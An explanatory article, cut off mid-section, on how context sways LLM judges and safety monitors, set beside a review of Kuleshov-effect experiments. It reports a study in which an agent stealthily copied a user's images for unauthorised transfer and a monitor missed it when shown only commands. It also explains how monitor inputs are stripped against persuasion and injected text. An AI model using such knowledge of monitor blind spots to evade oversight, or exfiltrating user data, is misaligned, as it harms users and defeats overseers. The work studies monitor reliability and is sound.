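# Juxtaposition effects: how surrounding material changes a language model's verdict on an identical response

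## What model judges and monitors read besides the response

Developers now routinely use one language model to assess the output of another. The assessing model, called a judge, receives a text, usually another model's response, and returns a score or a classification. A monitor is a judge that reads a model's conversation or actions to flag harm. A judge almost always receives other material with the response: instructions, usually the user's request, often earlier turns of the conversation, and sometimes documents, rival responses or verdicts on other texts. Juxtaposition effects occur when this surrounding material changes the verdict even though the response is word for word the same and deserves the same verdict.

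Suppose a monitor has to decide whether this invented response helps someone commit a crime: "A desk lock this small usually opens with a tension wrench and a rake pick. Keep light pressure on the wrench and draw the rake across the pins a few times. Stop if it binds, because the springs bend easily." The response appears in two transcripts. In both, the user's final message mentions having lost the key to the drawer and asks how to open it. The ten turns before that message are about restoring an old writing desk in one transcript and the plot of a novel about burglars in the other.

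The monitor should probably rate the response the same in both places, since the desk, the lock and the advice are the same, and people who write about burglars also lose keys. A strict reader could object that ten turns about burglary are some evidence, though weak, about whose desk it is. The objection would be right if the last message had named a neighbour's front door, so deciding whether the ratings should match requires a proper test of relevance. Only an experiment can show whether a monitor would rate the response the same, since that depends on the model. Film theory has a similar, older question in the Kuleshov effect, the claim that viewers read the same neutral face differently after different shots.

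Two words keep the parts of the problem apart. The target is the response or action under judgement, and the context is everything else the judge reads. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function of the same two things,

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the target, $C$ is the context and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict: a score, a label or a preference. With $x$ held fixed, one can ask whether a change in $C$ changes $\hat{y}$, and whether it ought to.

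### What the verdicts decide

The best-known use of model judges is benchmarking, in which a judge scores many models' answers to the same questions and the scores become a public ranking. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) also lists the training of reward models, which learn to predict the judge's preferences and then supply the signal that trains another model. You et al. add the filtering of synthetic training data. An error in a benchmark misreports a model's quality, but an error in either of the other two uses also affects the next model's training.

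Moderation works on a larger scale and with simpler questions. *Content moderation*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, includes a prompt that gives the model one message and a list of unsafe categories. The model then answers whether the message breaks the rules and, if so, which ones.

Model judges also decide which actions an agent may take. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that makes this decision for the company's coding agent. File reads and edits inside the project run without its review, but shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do damage go to the second model first, and it can block them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company made this the default for individual and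 team subscribers in August 2026.

All of these uses end in a decision, but many judges produce a score. A threshold converts the score into a decision, and the judge or monitor flags any target that scores above it. One version of the prompt in Anthropic's moderation guide returns a risk level from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The guide suggests that the operator might block high-risk messages automatically and send users with many medium-risk messages to human review, which sets two thresholds on one scale.

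Suppose the monitor gives the lock-picking response a 1 after the furniture transcript and a 2 after the burglary transcript, and the operator flags everything above 1. The one-point difference then determines whether the operator flags the response. An increase from 2 to 3 would have no effect, because both scores are above the threshold.

Judges that answer only yes or no also have a threshold, even though it isn't written as a number. In Claude Code, the model that approves actions first gives a single yes or no, and its instruction to "err on the side of blocking" lowers the threshold. Lowering a threshold reduces misses (the share of dangerous actions that get through) but raises false alarms (the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks). Flagged actions go to a slower check, where the model reads the same text but reasons before answering.

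### Forms of judging

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three usual forms of judging, pointwise, pairwise and listwise, in which the judge sees one response, two responses or a list, respectively. These categories leave out some of the material that can appear alongside the target response, so a finer division is useful here.

A judge has the least context when it sees one response alone, but it still reads more than the response. The sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model it is an expert evaluator and gives it a scale of 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, the question, the response and a format for the answer. The format puts the reasoning before the score, so the model's own reasoning is part of the context when it writes the score. Operators often add a rubric or a reference answer. If the response summarises documents or draws on them,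 the judge needs the documents as well. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this setting.

A judge that compares two responses reads a rival alongside the target. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) defines the input as a question, a reference response and a target response, and the possible verdicts as win, tie and lose. A stronger rival may properly turn a win into a loss, since the verdict is about the pair. The order of the two responses should not change the verdict, and the quality of the rival should not affect a judgment of the target by itself, such as whether it is harmful.

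Operators put many texts in one prompt mainly to save money, because they then include the instructions only once. Anthropic's moderation guide has a prompt like this, in which the model reads a series of numbered messages and lists those that break the rules. The operator wants a separate verdict on each message, not a ranking. But Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Judged in Company* that when a model grades the twelfth text in a batch of 25, its context also contains the other 24 texts and its own verdicts on the first eleven.

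An evaluator can also send the texts one at a time in a single conversation. The judge then sees every earlier text and verdict but none of the later texts. The context grows with each text, so the judge reads the hundredth after a long history of other people's messages.

Monitors commonly read a whole transcript. They may be judging the last response, one command in the middle or a pattern across many turns, with the rest as context. Some monitors get everything the agent saw, did and wrote while reasoning. The approving model in Claude Code gets much less. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose and the results its tools return, and keeps the user's messages and the commands. The agent's prose could persuade the approving model to make a bad decision, and tool results can contain hostile text from web pages and files. Because of these omissions, if the agent cancels a job the user never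 named, the approving model's input doesn't show whether the job number came from a database query or was made up.

Anthropic has also added context. The approving model now receives information on whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. Removing context that could wrongly sway the verdict and adding context needed to get it right both look sensible, and anyone who builds a monitor has to make both kinds of decision.

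### How a model gets from a prompt to a verdict

The judge is usually a decoder-only language model. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the arithmetic. The sequence can contain instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents, tool results and whatever the model itself has written so far. An operation called attention lets each position use information from all the positions before it. The model computes the next token's scores from the last position, so anything in the sequence can affect them.

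A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. For a judge that answers yes or no, and if all other tokens are negligible, it reduces to

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})/T}},$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the two scores and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises.

Suppose that, after the furniture transcript, a judge scores "yes, flag this" 0.4 below "no". At a temperature of 1, "yes" has a probability of 0.40, so a judge that always picks the likelier token does not flag the target. If the burglary plot raises "yes" by 0.6 relative to "no", the probability rises to 0.55 and the judge flags it. If "yes" instead starts 4 points behind, as it might for a plainly harmless target, the same increase raises its probability from 0.018 to 0.032, and the judge still does not flag it.

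A model's attention mechanism does not separate the response being judged from the text around it. Headings, tags and instructions such as "judge only the last message" can show the model where the response begins, and training may have taught the model to follow them. But they are tokens in the same sequence, and they work through the same attention as the surrounding text. The architecture therefore allows context to change a verdict, but does not determine whether a given context will, or in which direction.

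### Why the same prompt can give two verdicts

Before attributing a changed verdict to the context, an experimenter has to know how often verdicts change when the context stays the same. Some of this variation is deliberate, because at temperatures above zero the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities. A judge with a probability of 0.40 for "yes" will therefore flag the target in about four runs out of ten. If the judge reasons before it answers, one different word early on can also change the reasoning that follows.

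Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top token, repeated verdicts on the same input still differ now and then. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests at that moment affects how it splits up the additions, which shifts the model's scores very slightly. The content of the other users' requests does not affect the judgement. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, is more cautious about commercial judges and treats this kind of mechanism as a hypothesis.

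Such tiny shifts matter mostly for close calls. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), their effect is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Close calls are also the verdicts that a change of context can most easily reverse.

### Flips, the noise floor and AUROC

A flip is a target whose yes/no verdict differs between two conditions, such as the two transcripts about the lock. The flip rate is the share of targets that flip. Some papers calculate it differently, so their figures should be compared with care. Yagubyan repeats one judgement many times and reports the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. Ayyagari reports the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a judge returns yes eight times and no twice, the rate is 20% by Yagubyan's measure and 36% by Ayyagari's (16 of the 45 possible pairs).

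The noise floor is the share of verdicts that flip when nothing meaningful has changed. The simplest way to measure it is to repeat the prompt exactly. Suppose a monitor judges 100 responses after each of two transcripts and nine verdicts flip. If seven flip when the experimenter reruns the same prompt, the nine are weak evidence that the transcripts affected the verdicts. Xie and Alanwar also use trivial edits, such as rewording an instruction, which make a fairer comparison because any change of context also changes some wording. Ayyagari uses "noise floor" differently, to mean the limit on how finely a leaderboard can separate neighbouring models.

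A juxtaposition effect is a change in the verdict on an identical target caused by context that does not change the correct verdict. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing the correct verdict, or at least knowing that it did not change. Relevant context changes what the target means or does, and so may change the correct verdict. For example, a monitor is right to pass instructions for opening the user's own desk and then flag the same instructions for opening a neighbour's door, so this change in verdict is not a juxtaposition effect.

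AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the common measure of how well a judge tells harmful targets from harmless ones, which flip rates do not capture. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful target scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Suppose three harmful responses score 8, 6 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 1. The harmful response scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 4 against 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if some context added two points to all six. But a monitor that flags scores above 5 would then flag four responses instead of two, and one of the two newly flagged responses would be harmless.

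## The Kuleshov experiment and its replications

The Kuleshov effect is named after Lev Kuleshov (1899–1970), a Soviet film-maker and theorist who believed that a film gets its meaning from the way its shots are joined. In the late 1910s or early 1920s, he reportedly took a close-up of Ivan Mozzhukhin, a star of Tsarist cinema, showing no particular emotion, and joined it in turn to shots of some soup, a dead woman in her coffin and a child with a toy bear. Viewers supposedly admired how well Mozzhukhin acted hunger, grief and joy.

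No copy of the film survives, nor any record from the time of how Kuleshov ran the test. We have only later accounts by Kuleshov and his collaborator Vsevolod Pudovkin, and they differ. *An examination of the Kuleshov effect using still photographs* (Mullennix, Barber and Cory, 2019) cites a version by Pudovkin with the soup, a dead woman and a little girl, in which the audience saw heavy pensiveness, deep sorrow and happiness in the actor's face. In Pudovkin's 1929 version, the dead person is a child and the third shot shows a woman, whom the audience thought the actor was eyeing with lust. Most retellings say the audience saw hunger when the actor was paired with the soup, but hunger appears in neither of these versions.

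The gaps in what is known about the procedure are more serious than the disagreement about the pictures. Nobody knows what Kuleshov told the audience beforehand or how he judged its reactions, as Gizmodo's *Can the Kuleshov Effect really control your perception of other people's feelings?* points out. Asking people what a famous actor is expressing already suggests that he is expressing something. The face may not have been blank, either. In *Cryptic Emotions and the Emergence of a Metatheory of Mind* (Cutting and Armstrong, 2018), participants rated the expressions in the silent close-ups that often end conversations in Hollywood films as slightly negative and slightly aroused. An expression like that gives viewers something to interpret, and without the footage nobody can check whether Mozzhukhin had one.

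Kuleshov had also found that viewers will join unrelated places. While shooting a film in 1918, he needed actors to look at electric cables on poles, so he spliced shots of the actors looking off camera with shots of poles in another part of Moscow. Ildirar and Ewing (2018), in *Revisiting the Kuleshov Effect with First-Time Viewers*, treat this as half of the Kuleshov effect. The viewer has to take the two shots as one place and time before the coffin can affect how the face looks.

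### Experiments with film sequences

The best-known early attempt to repeat the experiment failed. In 1992 Stephen Prince and Wayne Hensley filmed an actor's neutral face and showed it before and after a shot of a bowl of soup, a woman in a coffin or a child with a teddy bear. Each of their 137 participants judged one clip, using a checklist of emotions that included "no emotion". According to Gizmodo, 88% of those who saw only the face called it neutral, compared with 68% of those who saw it with the soup and 61% with the child or the coffin.

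Most people therefore saw no emotion in any version. The scenes may still have had an effect, since the share who saw some emotion rose from 12% to between 32% and 39%. But the emotions they chose were not the ones the scenes should have suggested, according to Calbi, Heimann and colleagues (2017) in *How Context Influences Our Perception of Emotional Faces*. The experiment was also small for its design. Even if the 137 people had split evenly into three groups, the margin of error on a figure of 61% would be about 14 percentage points either way.

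Prince and Hensley suggested that early audiences, unlike modern students, were naive about film. Ildirar and Ewing tested this in rural Turkey with 20 people who had never watched film or television and 20 from a similar background who had. Both groups saw a man's expressionless face followed by a plate of soup, a gravestone or a little girl. The experienced viewers showed the effect, though explicitly only for sadness. The first-time viewers did not show it, and saw a man and then, separately, a plate of soup. This is the opposite of what the naivety explanation predicts. In earlier work, first-time viewers connected two shots when a woman lowered her head and the next shot showed a pair of shoes, so a clear enough cue could help them.

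Later experimenters had each participant judge many faces. In 2006 Dean Mobbs and colleagues showed 14 people in a brain scanner slowly zooming pictures that other people had rated as positive, neutral or negative. After each picture, participants saw a face that was neutral, slightly happy or slightly fearful. The pictures changed how participants rated the faces and also changed the activity in several brain regions, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. However, the experimenters had told participants that each face was a reaction to the picture before it, so anyone who used the picture to judge the face was following the instructions.

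In *Does the Kuleshov effect really exist?* (2016), Barratt, Rédei and colleagues left viewers to connect the face with the scene themselves. They showed 36 participants 24 sequences in which a neutral face, turned to look at something off screen, appeared before and after a scene of happiness, sadness, hunger, fear or desire. A sixth condition had no emotional scene. Participants rated each face's valence (how negative or positive the emotion seemed) and arousal (how calm or excited the person seemed), and chose a label for the emotion. The labels tended to match the scenes. Participants rated faces as most negative and calmest when paired with sad scenes, and as most positive and most excited when paired with scenes of desire. Eye tracking did not show the expected differences between conditions.

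Calbi and her colleagues published a simpler version in 2017, with 28 Italian adults, 18 sequences and only frightening, happy and neutral scenes. Each sequence lasted six seconds, with the scene taking up the middle three. On a nine-point scale, participants rated faces 1.25 points lower in valence and 1.29 points higher in arousal with frightening scenes than with neutral ones. Happy scenes had no significant effect on either rating.

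Frightening scenes raised the share of "fear" answers from 11.3% after neutral scenes to 24.4%, and happy scenes raised "happiness" from 20.2% to 35.7%. Calbi and colleagues instead compare the labels with 14.3%, the share each of the seven options would get if people chose evenly. The neutral scenes are a better baseline because choices were uneven there too, with 25% of answers "sadness" and 1.2% "disgust". The shifts are large, although about three quarters of the answers after a frightening scene were something other than fear. Participants had no "neutral" option, so those who thought the face showed nothing had to name an emotion or choose "other" and write something in.

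The same group repeated the design while recording brain activity. In *How context influences the interpretation of facial expressions* (Calbi, Siri and colleagues, 2019), participants watched 288 sequences, and the analysis of ratings included 18 participants. Frightening scenes lowered the faces' valence ratings by 0.93 points relative to neutral scenes, and happy scenes raised them by 0.46, which was significant this time. But the electrical signals differed from those of people seeing emotional faces. One signal, which appears about 170 milliseconds after a face, was stronger following neutral scenes. A later signal was stronger following emotional scenes, as it often is when a picture doesn't fit what came before, and it did not differ between fear and happiness. The group concluded that the brain still registered the face as neutral, even though the person then rated it as emotional.

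Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reexamining the Kuleshov effect*, thought zooming photographs were a poor substitute for film. They worked with a professional director, shot 30 actors holding a neutral expression and gave each actor a background that matched the scene. Fifty-nine people watched the sequences on a laptop and rated valence from −1 to 1. The average ratings were −0.45 with frightening scenes, 0.07 with neutral ones and 0.27 with happy ones. Another 31 people watched the sequences in a scanner, with gaps of four to six seconds between shots, and rated valence from −4 to 4. Their average ratings, in the same order, were −1.48, −0.16 and 0.89.

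These effects are among the largest in the literature, but the study compared different faces. Each actor appeared with only one kind of scene, and the backgrounds and lighting also differed. Twelve people who rated the faces beforehand found no difference in valence between the three groups, which is somewhat reassuring, but the sample was small. Participants could also partly guess the expected answers, because the laptop scale ran from "fearful" through "neutral" to "happy", matching the three kinds of scene, and the experimenters showed all the scenes of one kind together.

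The scanner results are harder to interpret than the ratings. Brain activity was greater for the second view of the face than for the first in 46 clusters after frightening scenes and 51 after happy ones, but also in 55 after neutral ones. When the researchers subtracted the neutral pattern, ten clusters remained for each emotion, so the scene still affected the brain while the face was on screen. Viewers may have seen emotion in the face, or they may just have been still reacting to the scene itself.

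### Two experiments with photographs

Two further experiments removed most of the elements of film, and their results conflict. In both, participants rated a photograph and then saw a neutral face looking straight at them. They had not seen the face beforehand and were not told that it was related to the photograph.

In the earlier study, Mullennix and colleagues had 44 American students judge 18 faces three times each, after pleasant, neutral and unpleasant photographs from a standard set with known ratings. In a pilot test, about 86% of judgements of these faces were "neutral". Students first said how much they liked the photograph, then rated the face's valence and arousal, and finally chose one of seven labels for it, including "neutral".

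The unpleasant photographs changed the label on roughly one face in 18. Out of 18 faces, students called an average of 3.55 "sad" after unpleasant photographs and 2.50 after neutral ones. They called 1.14 "happy" after unpleasant photographs, 1.86 after neutral ones and 2.30 after pleasant ones, though the last two figures do not differ significantly. Students' valence ratings, on a nine-point scale, fell from 3.58 after neutral photographs to 3.10 after unpleasant ones, and pleasant photographs did not raise them. Students also rated faces as slightly calmer after unpleasant photographs, even though those photographs were the most arousing of the three kinds.

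Szaszkó and Loebus (2026), in *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization*, ran a much longer experiment on 32 psychology students in Vienna. Each student completed 486 trials, 162 after each kind of photograph. The photographs again came from a set with known ratings, and the students re-rated each one on a seven-point scale from negative to positive. The face was a looping two-second video, which the students rated on the same scale and labelled as happy, sad, neutral, fearful or disgusted.

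The photographs' average ratings differed as intended, at 5.74 for the positive ones, 4.51 for the neutral ones and 2.96 for the negative ones. The faces that followed averaged 3.98, 3.93 and 3.87. The differences between the faces are statistically significant but tiny. Positive and negative photographs differed by 2.78 points, while the faces that followed them differed by 0.11, and the kind of photograph explained only 0.2% of the variation in face ratings. Compared with faces after neutral photographs, ratings rose by 0.05 standard deviations after positive photographs and fell by 0.08 after negative ones.

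The photographs had no detectable effect on the labels. The largest difference in how often students chose any label was 0.9 percentage points. The experiment had only 32 students, but it had more than 15,000 trials. Negative photographs raised the share of "sad" labels by 0.8 points relative to neutral ones, with a standard error of 0.5. Mullennix and colleagues had found a rise of almost six points, which the later data appear to rule out for this design. The reported standard errors may be too small if students differed a lot in how they responded to the photographs, but a lack of data is still unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two results.

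### Why the results disagree

Szaszkó and Loebus found no effect on the labels, which they attribute mainly to the lack of film continuity. In an ordinary film the actor looks off screen, the next shot shows what is there, and the viewer takes the two as one space. In their study the faces looked into the camera, and a rating task came between the photograph and the face. This would explain why their result differs from those of Barratt's and Calbi's groups, but not why Mullennix and colleagues found that the labels changed in a design with the same breaks in continuity. Prince and Hensley used a proper film sequence and found no effect.

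Explaining the results by gaze direction has the same difficulty. The faces in the Barratt, Calbi and Cao experiments looked off camera, which probably helps viewers connect the shots. But the men shown to the experienced viewers in Turkey looked straight into the camera, and the viewers still saw sadness after the gravestone. Ildirar and Ewing believe Mozzhukhin also looked into the camera.

A second shot of the face might matter for a different reason. When the face returns after the scene, it looks like a reaction, which suggests an emotion even if the face hasn't changed. Szaszkó and Loebus left this shot out to make their test stricter. The largest shifts in valence came from experiments that showed the face twice, but none of these studies compared the two arrangements directly. Calbi's group named that comparison as future work.

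Critics of the early studies often complained that the experimenters chose their material by eye. Prince and Hensley did not check beforehand how emotional their scenes were or how neutral their actor looked, and Barratt's group took its scenes from online sources without having them rated first. Poor material could hide an effect or create a false one. Unrated scenes can't explain the disagreement between the two photograph experiments, since both used rated photographs, but the faces might. Szaszkó and Loebus had only seven people screen the videos, and students still saw an emotion in 29% of trials after neutral photographs. They suggest that this may have hidden an effect on labels. But students in the 2019 experiment saw an emotion after neutral photographs even more often, in 56% of trials, and the photographs still affected the labels.

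A delay of several seconds doesn't seem to matter much. In the 2019 photograph experiment, an average of 10.2 seconds passed between the start of the liking rating and the choice of a label, with other ratings in between. The effect also appeared in both scanner experiments despite the gaps in them.

The list of answers matters more. A person who sees no emotion in a face but has no "neutral" option must still choose a label, and the scene is the most obvious clue. That could turn a slight leaning into a large shift in labels. The results are consistent with this. Labels moved by 13 to 16 percentage points in the 2017 Calbi experiment, which had no neutral option, and by at most about six points relative to neutral photographs in the 2019 photograph experiment, which had one. Since labels moved in both, forced choice can only be part of the explanation.

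Two differences in wording may explain more of the gap between the photograph experiments than anything about film. Mullennix and colleagues told students that the people in the portraits had been looking at things that provoked emotional reactions. That gives a viewer a reason to look for an emotion and, perhaps, to guess that the last photograph caused it. It may also be why students called only 44% of the faces neutral even after neutral photographs, compared with 86% in the pilot. The questions also differed. Students in 2019 judged what the person was feeling, whereas those in 2026 answered "Which emotion does this face display?" Someone can feel sad behind a blank face, so a photograph could reasonably affect the first answer but not the second. No experiment has tested either difference on its own.

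The most awkward possibility is that participants guessed what the experimenters wanted. After seeing dozens of blank faces alongside coffins and puppies, a student may well work out that the face is supposed to match. Mullennix and colleagues reply that participants' labels would then match the photographs every time. This is too strong, because a guess could influence only some answers. Cao and colleagues found no difference between the seven people in their laptop experiment who had heard of the Kuleshov effect and the 52 who had not, but seven is a small group, and people can guess the purpose without having heard of the effect. Calbi and colleagues admit that they cannot exclude this explanation for their EEG study.

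The 2026 experiment is some evidence against a simple version of the explanation that viewers guess the experiment's purpose and answer accordingly. Its psychology students had 486 chances to notice the pattern, and their labels still did not change. But they had less reason to think that the face and the photograph belonged together. Features such as an averted gaze and a second shot help a viewer see a face as a reaction, but they also make the experiment's purpose easier to guess. The larger effects in film sequences therefore fit both explanations.

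### Three accounts of the effect

If some of the effect is real, one explanation is that the scene creates an expectation. A viewer who has seen a snake expects the next face to look frightened, and their judgement shifts towards that expression. Mobbs and colleagues favoured this explanation, and the EEG results support it, since the later signal looked like a response to a face that didn't fit the scene. The support would be stronger if the experiment had included happy or frightened faces, because all the faces were neutral and so never matched an emotional scene.

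Another explanation is that the snake frightens the viewer, who then attributes the fear to the face. If the viewer's feelings are the cause, arousing scenes should have the most influence. Calbi's group preferred this explanation in 2017 because frightening scenes changed the ratings and happy ones did not, and because Barratt's group had found strong effects with desire. This explanation would also account for the small shift in valence without any change of label in 2026. The instructions there defined valence as the emotional impression that the photograph or face evoked, so students could have carried some of their feeling about the photograph over to the next rating, or just some of their position on the scale. The calmer faces after unpleasant photographs in 2019 count against this explanation, as does the lack of any difference between fear and happiness in the later EEG signal. By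 2019 Calbi's group had moved towards an explanation based on viewers' expectations of how they would feel in the situation.

In the last account, the viewer reasons that the actor is looking at a coffin, that people who look at coffins are usually sad, and that he is therefore probably sad. This requires the viewer to believe that the actor can see the coffin. The Turkish experiment is the best evidence for this account, because people who did not connect the shots showed no effect. Each group had only 20 people, and the groups differed in age by several years and perhaps in other ways. Still, the result is hard to explain if a sad picture is enough to make the next face look sad.

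On this account the viewer may be judging reasonably, because the coffin is evidence about the man's feelings. The viewer goes wrong only if the coffin was not really in front of the man, as it was not for Mozzhukhin, or if the question was about the face alone. On the other two accounts, the scene changes the judgement whether or not it is evidence about the person. The accounts are compatible, and Barratt's group, which considered a similar set of mechanisms, could not tell them apart with its data.

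### How large the effect is, and when it appears

The table shows how far a face's average valence rating shifted relative to neutral scenes or photographs. The rating scales differ in length, so each shift is a percentage of its scale's full range, which allows a rough comparison.

| Experiment | Participants in the analysis | How the face and scene were connected | Negative context | Positive context |
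|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, laptop | 59 | Film, matched background, face shown twice | −26.0 | +10.0 |
| Cao and colleagues, scanner | 31 | The same film with gaps between shots | −16.5 | +13.1 |
| Calbi and colleagues, 2017 | 28 | Averted gaze, face shown twice | −15.6 | +6.5 (not significant) |
| Calbi and colleagues, 2019 | 18 | Averted gaze, face shown twice | −11.6 | +5.8 |
| Mullennix and colleagues | 44 | Separate photographs, faces described as reactions | −6.0 | −1.0 (not significant) |
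| Szaszkó and Loebus | 32 | Separate photograph and video | −1.0 | +0.8 |

The negative shifts get smaller down the table, roughly as the connection between the face and the scene gets weaker. The positive shifts are less regular, but they are also largest with film and close to zero with separate photographs. The experiments also differ in their scenes, faces, scales and instructions, so the order does not prove that the connection is the cause. The top figure is probably too high, because it comes from different actors and a scale with only three named points.

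Whether the Kuleshov effect exists therefore depends on how it is defined. Barratt's group concluded that some sort of effect exists, while Urtado, in a 2020 Portuguese-language review, wrote that no study had proved it. The experiments do not support the claim that an audience will confidently see grief, joy or lust in a blank face. Even in the 2017 Calbi experiment, which offered no neutral option, participants never chose the expected label even 40% of the time. Results from several laboratories do support the weaker claim that a scene can shift the average judgement of a neutral face towards the scene's emotion.

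Negative scenes shift valence more reliably than positive ones. In all six experiments in the table, negative scenes shifted valence more than positive scenes did, and in two of them the positive shift was absent or not significant. The effect does not need moving pictures, an averted gaze or a second shot of the face, and it can last at least ten seconds. When viewers have no reason to connect the face with the scene, it can be as small as a sixteenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

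## When the context should change the verdict

An agent creates a folder called "upload" and copies every image from the user's picture folder into it. This is harmless if the agent is making a backup, but it is a step in a theft if the agent is collecting the images so that someone can secretly take them. A monitor should pass the command in the first case and flag it in the second, even though the command is the same.

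The theft version comes from *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, in which Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 52 harmful computer tasks and had other models monitor them. In this task, the agent was told to move the images stealthily for a later unauthorised transfer to Google Drive. The monitor flagged the task when it saw the instruction and the agent's reasoning, but not when it saw only the commands.

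The task was a theft both times, and the extra context only gave the monitor information it could not get from the commands alone. Without that information, the monitor's verdict was wrong but not unreasonable, because people often copy pictures. Across the other tasks, too, Tian and colleagues found that monitors usually caught somewhat less when they saw only the actions. In rare cases, a monitor excused something harmful because of the agent's reasoning. Every task in these tests was harmful, so the detection rates don't show whether the extra context would also have led monitors to flag genuine backups.

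### The argument that a changed verdict is an error

The usual case for treating a changed verdict as a fault has four steps:

1. The target is identical in the two conditions.
2. The difference in context does not alter what the target means, what effects it has or which policy applies to it.
3. The correct verdict depends only on those things, so it is the same in both conditions.
4. If the judge gives two different verdicts, at least one of them is an error.

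An experimenter can guarantee that the target is identical by copying and pasting it. The conclusion that one of the two verdicts is wrong does follow, but it doesn't identify which one. It also doesn't show that the context caused the error, which could be noise.

Most disputes will be about the claim that the context makes no relevant difference. That claim overlooks that context can give the monitor relevant information without changing the facts it is judging. In the theft example, the meaning, the effects and the policy were the same whether or not the monitor saw the instruction. The argument correctly implies that one of the two verdicts was wrong, but the monitor made that error without the context, and adding the context corrected it.

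The argument therefore works better if "the correct verdict" means the best verdict the judge could reach from the information it has. This standard is fairer because it doesn't fault a verdict for missing information the judge lacked. The argument then also requires that the context give the judge no evidence about the target's meaning or effects.

Research on courts makes a similar distinction. *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding* (2020), a study of 105 Dutch criminal trial judges, defines a context effect as an unintended effect on conviction of "non-probative information", which has no bearing on whether the defendant did it. Deciding whether information is non-probative can take as much argument as deciding the case, and the same is true of the context around a model's response.

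### Hard cases

The simplest counterexample is the one-word response "yes", which might answer whether a shop opens on Sundays or whether two medicines are safe to take together. The word means almost nothing without the question, so a judge that always gave it the same accuracy score would be useless. Many longer responses also depend on context, though less heavily, because they contain phrases such as "the second file" or "do that again".

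Even a complete answer can be good for one person and bad for another. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer may depend on whether the person is pregnant or has high blood pressure. They had people and models compare pairs of responses to 1,881 queries, with and without invented details about what the user needed. The details raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points, presumably because evaluators without them had been making different guesses about the user. The details could also reverse the ranking of two models, but the models in that comparison saw the details before answering, so the responses were no longer the same.

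A harder case is a model writing that mixing bleach with ammonia releases a toxic gas. In one transcript the user has asked how to clean a bathroom, and in the other the user has just said they want to hurt a flatmate. The sentence means the same in both, so a judge of accuracy should give it the same score. A harm monitor's verdict should depend on its policy. If the policy prohibits practical help to anyone who has stated an intent to harm, the response breaks it only in the second transcript. If the policy is based on whether the response gives the user a dangerous ability they didn't have, the verdict should hardly change, because the warning is printed on the bottle. An experimenter using a case like this has to settle the policy before looking at the verdicts.

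The right verdict on a refusal depends on what the judge is assessing. "I can't help with that" is a good response to a request for a bomb recipe and a poor one to a request for a pie recipe, so a judge of helpfulness should score it differently in the two cases. A harm monitor should normally pass the refusal in both, since it gives the user nothing to misuse. If the monitor flags it after the bomb request, the harmful request has probably affected the verdict on a harmless response. Refusals are therefore good test cases, provided the monitor has clear instructions to judge the response and not the user.

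The most difficult case is one in which earlier turns change how likely harm is. Suppose a user asks for a template of a letter from a bank. The request could come from a fraudster or from someone who trains bank staff. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is harmful:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{harmful})}{P(x\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

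Here $x$ is the request, and the last fraction is the odds that the request is harmful, before the monitor reads it. Suppose a fraudster is twice as likely as an honest user to write this request. If 1% of similar users' requests are harmful, this one has about a 2% probability of being harmful. If the same user's earlier turns suggest a rate of 30%, the probability is about 46%. A monitor that flags anything above 25% should flag the request only in the second case, although its wording is the same in both.

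This reasoning depends on the earlier turns being evidence about the current one, which they usually are if they come from the same user. If an operator has put unrelated people's messages in one prompt, one person's fraud is weak evidence about the next person's letter. The earlier rate also matters less when the target is clear. If the wording were a thousand times as likely to come from a fraudster as from anyone else, the probability would be 91% in the first case and 99.8% in the second, and the monitor should flag both.

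An operator might also require the monitor to judge every message on its own. Changing a verdict because of the user's earlier messages would then be an error, even if it made the monitor's guesses more accurate. Many courts similarly restrict what a jury may hear about a defendant's earlier convictions, although the convictions may well be informative, because the trial is about the present charge.

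### Explanations, relevant and shuffled

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested how well 13 models tell useful context from useless context when acting as judges. Three of the models were trained specifically as safety judges. In most of the tests, the judge had to classify a user's request as safe or unsafe. The researchers also tested model responses and report consistent results.

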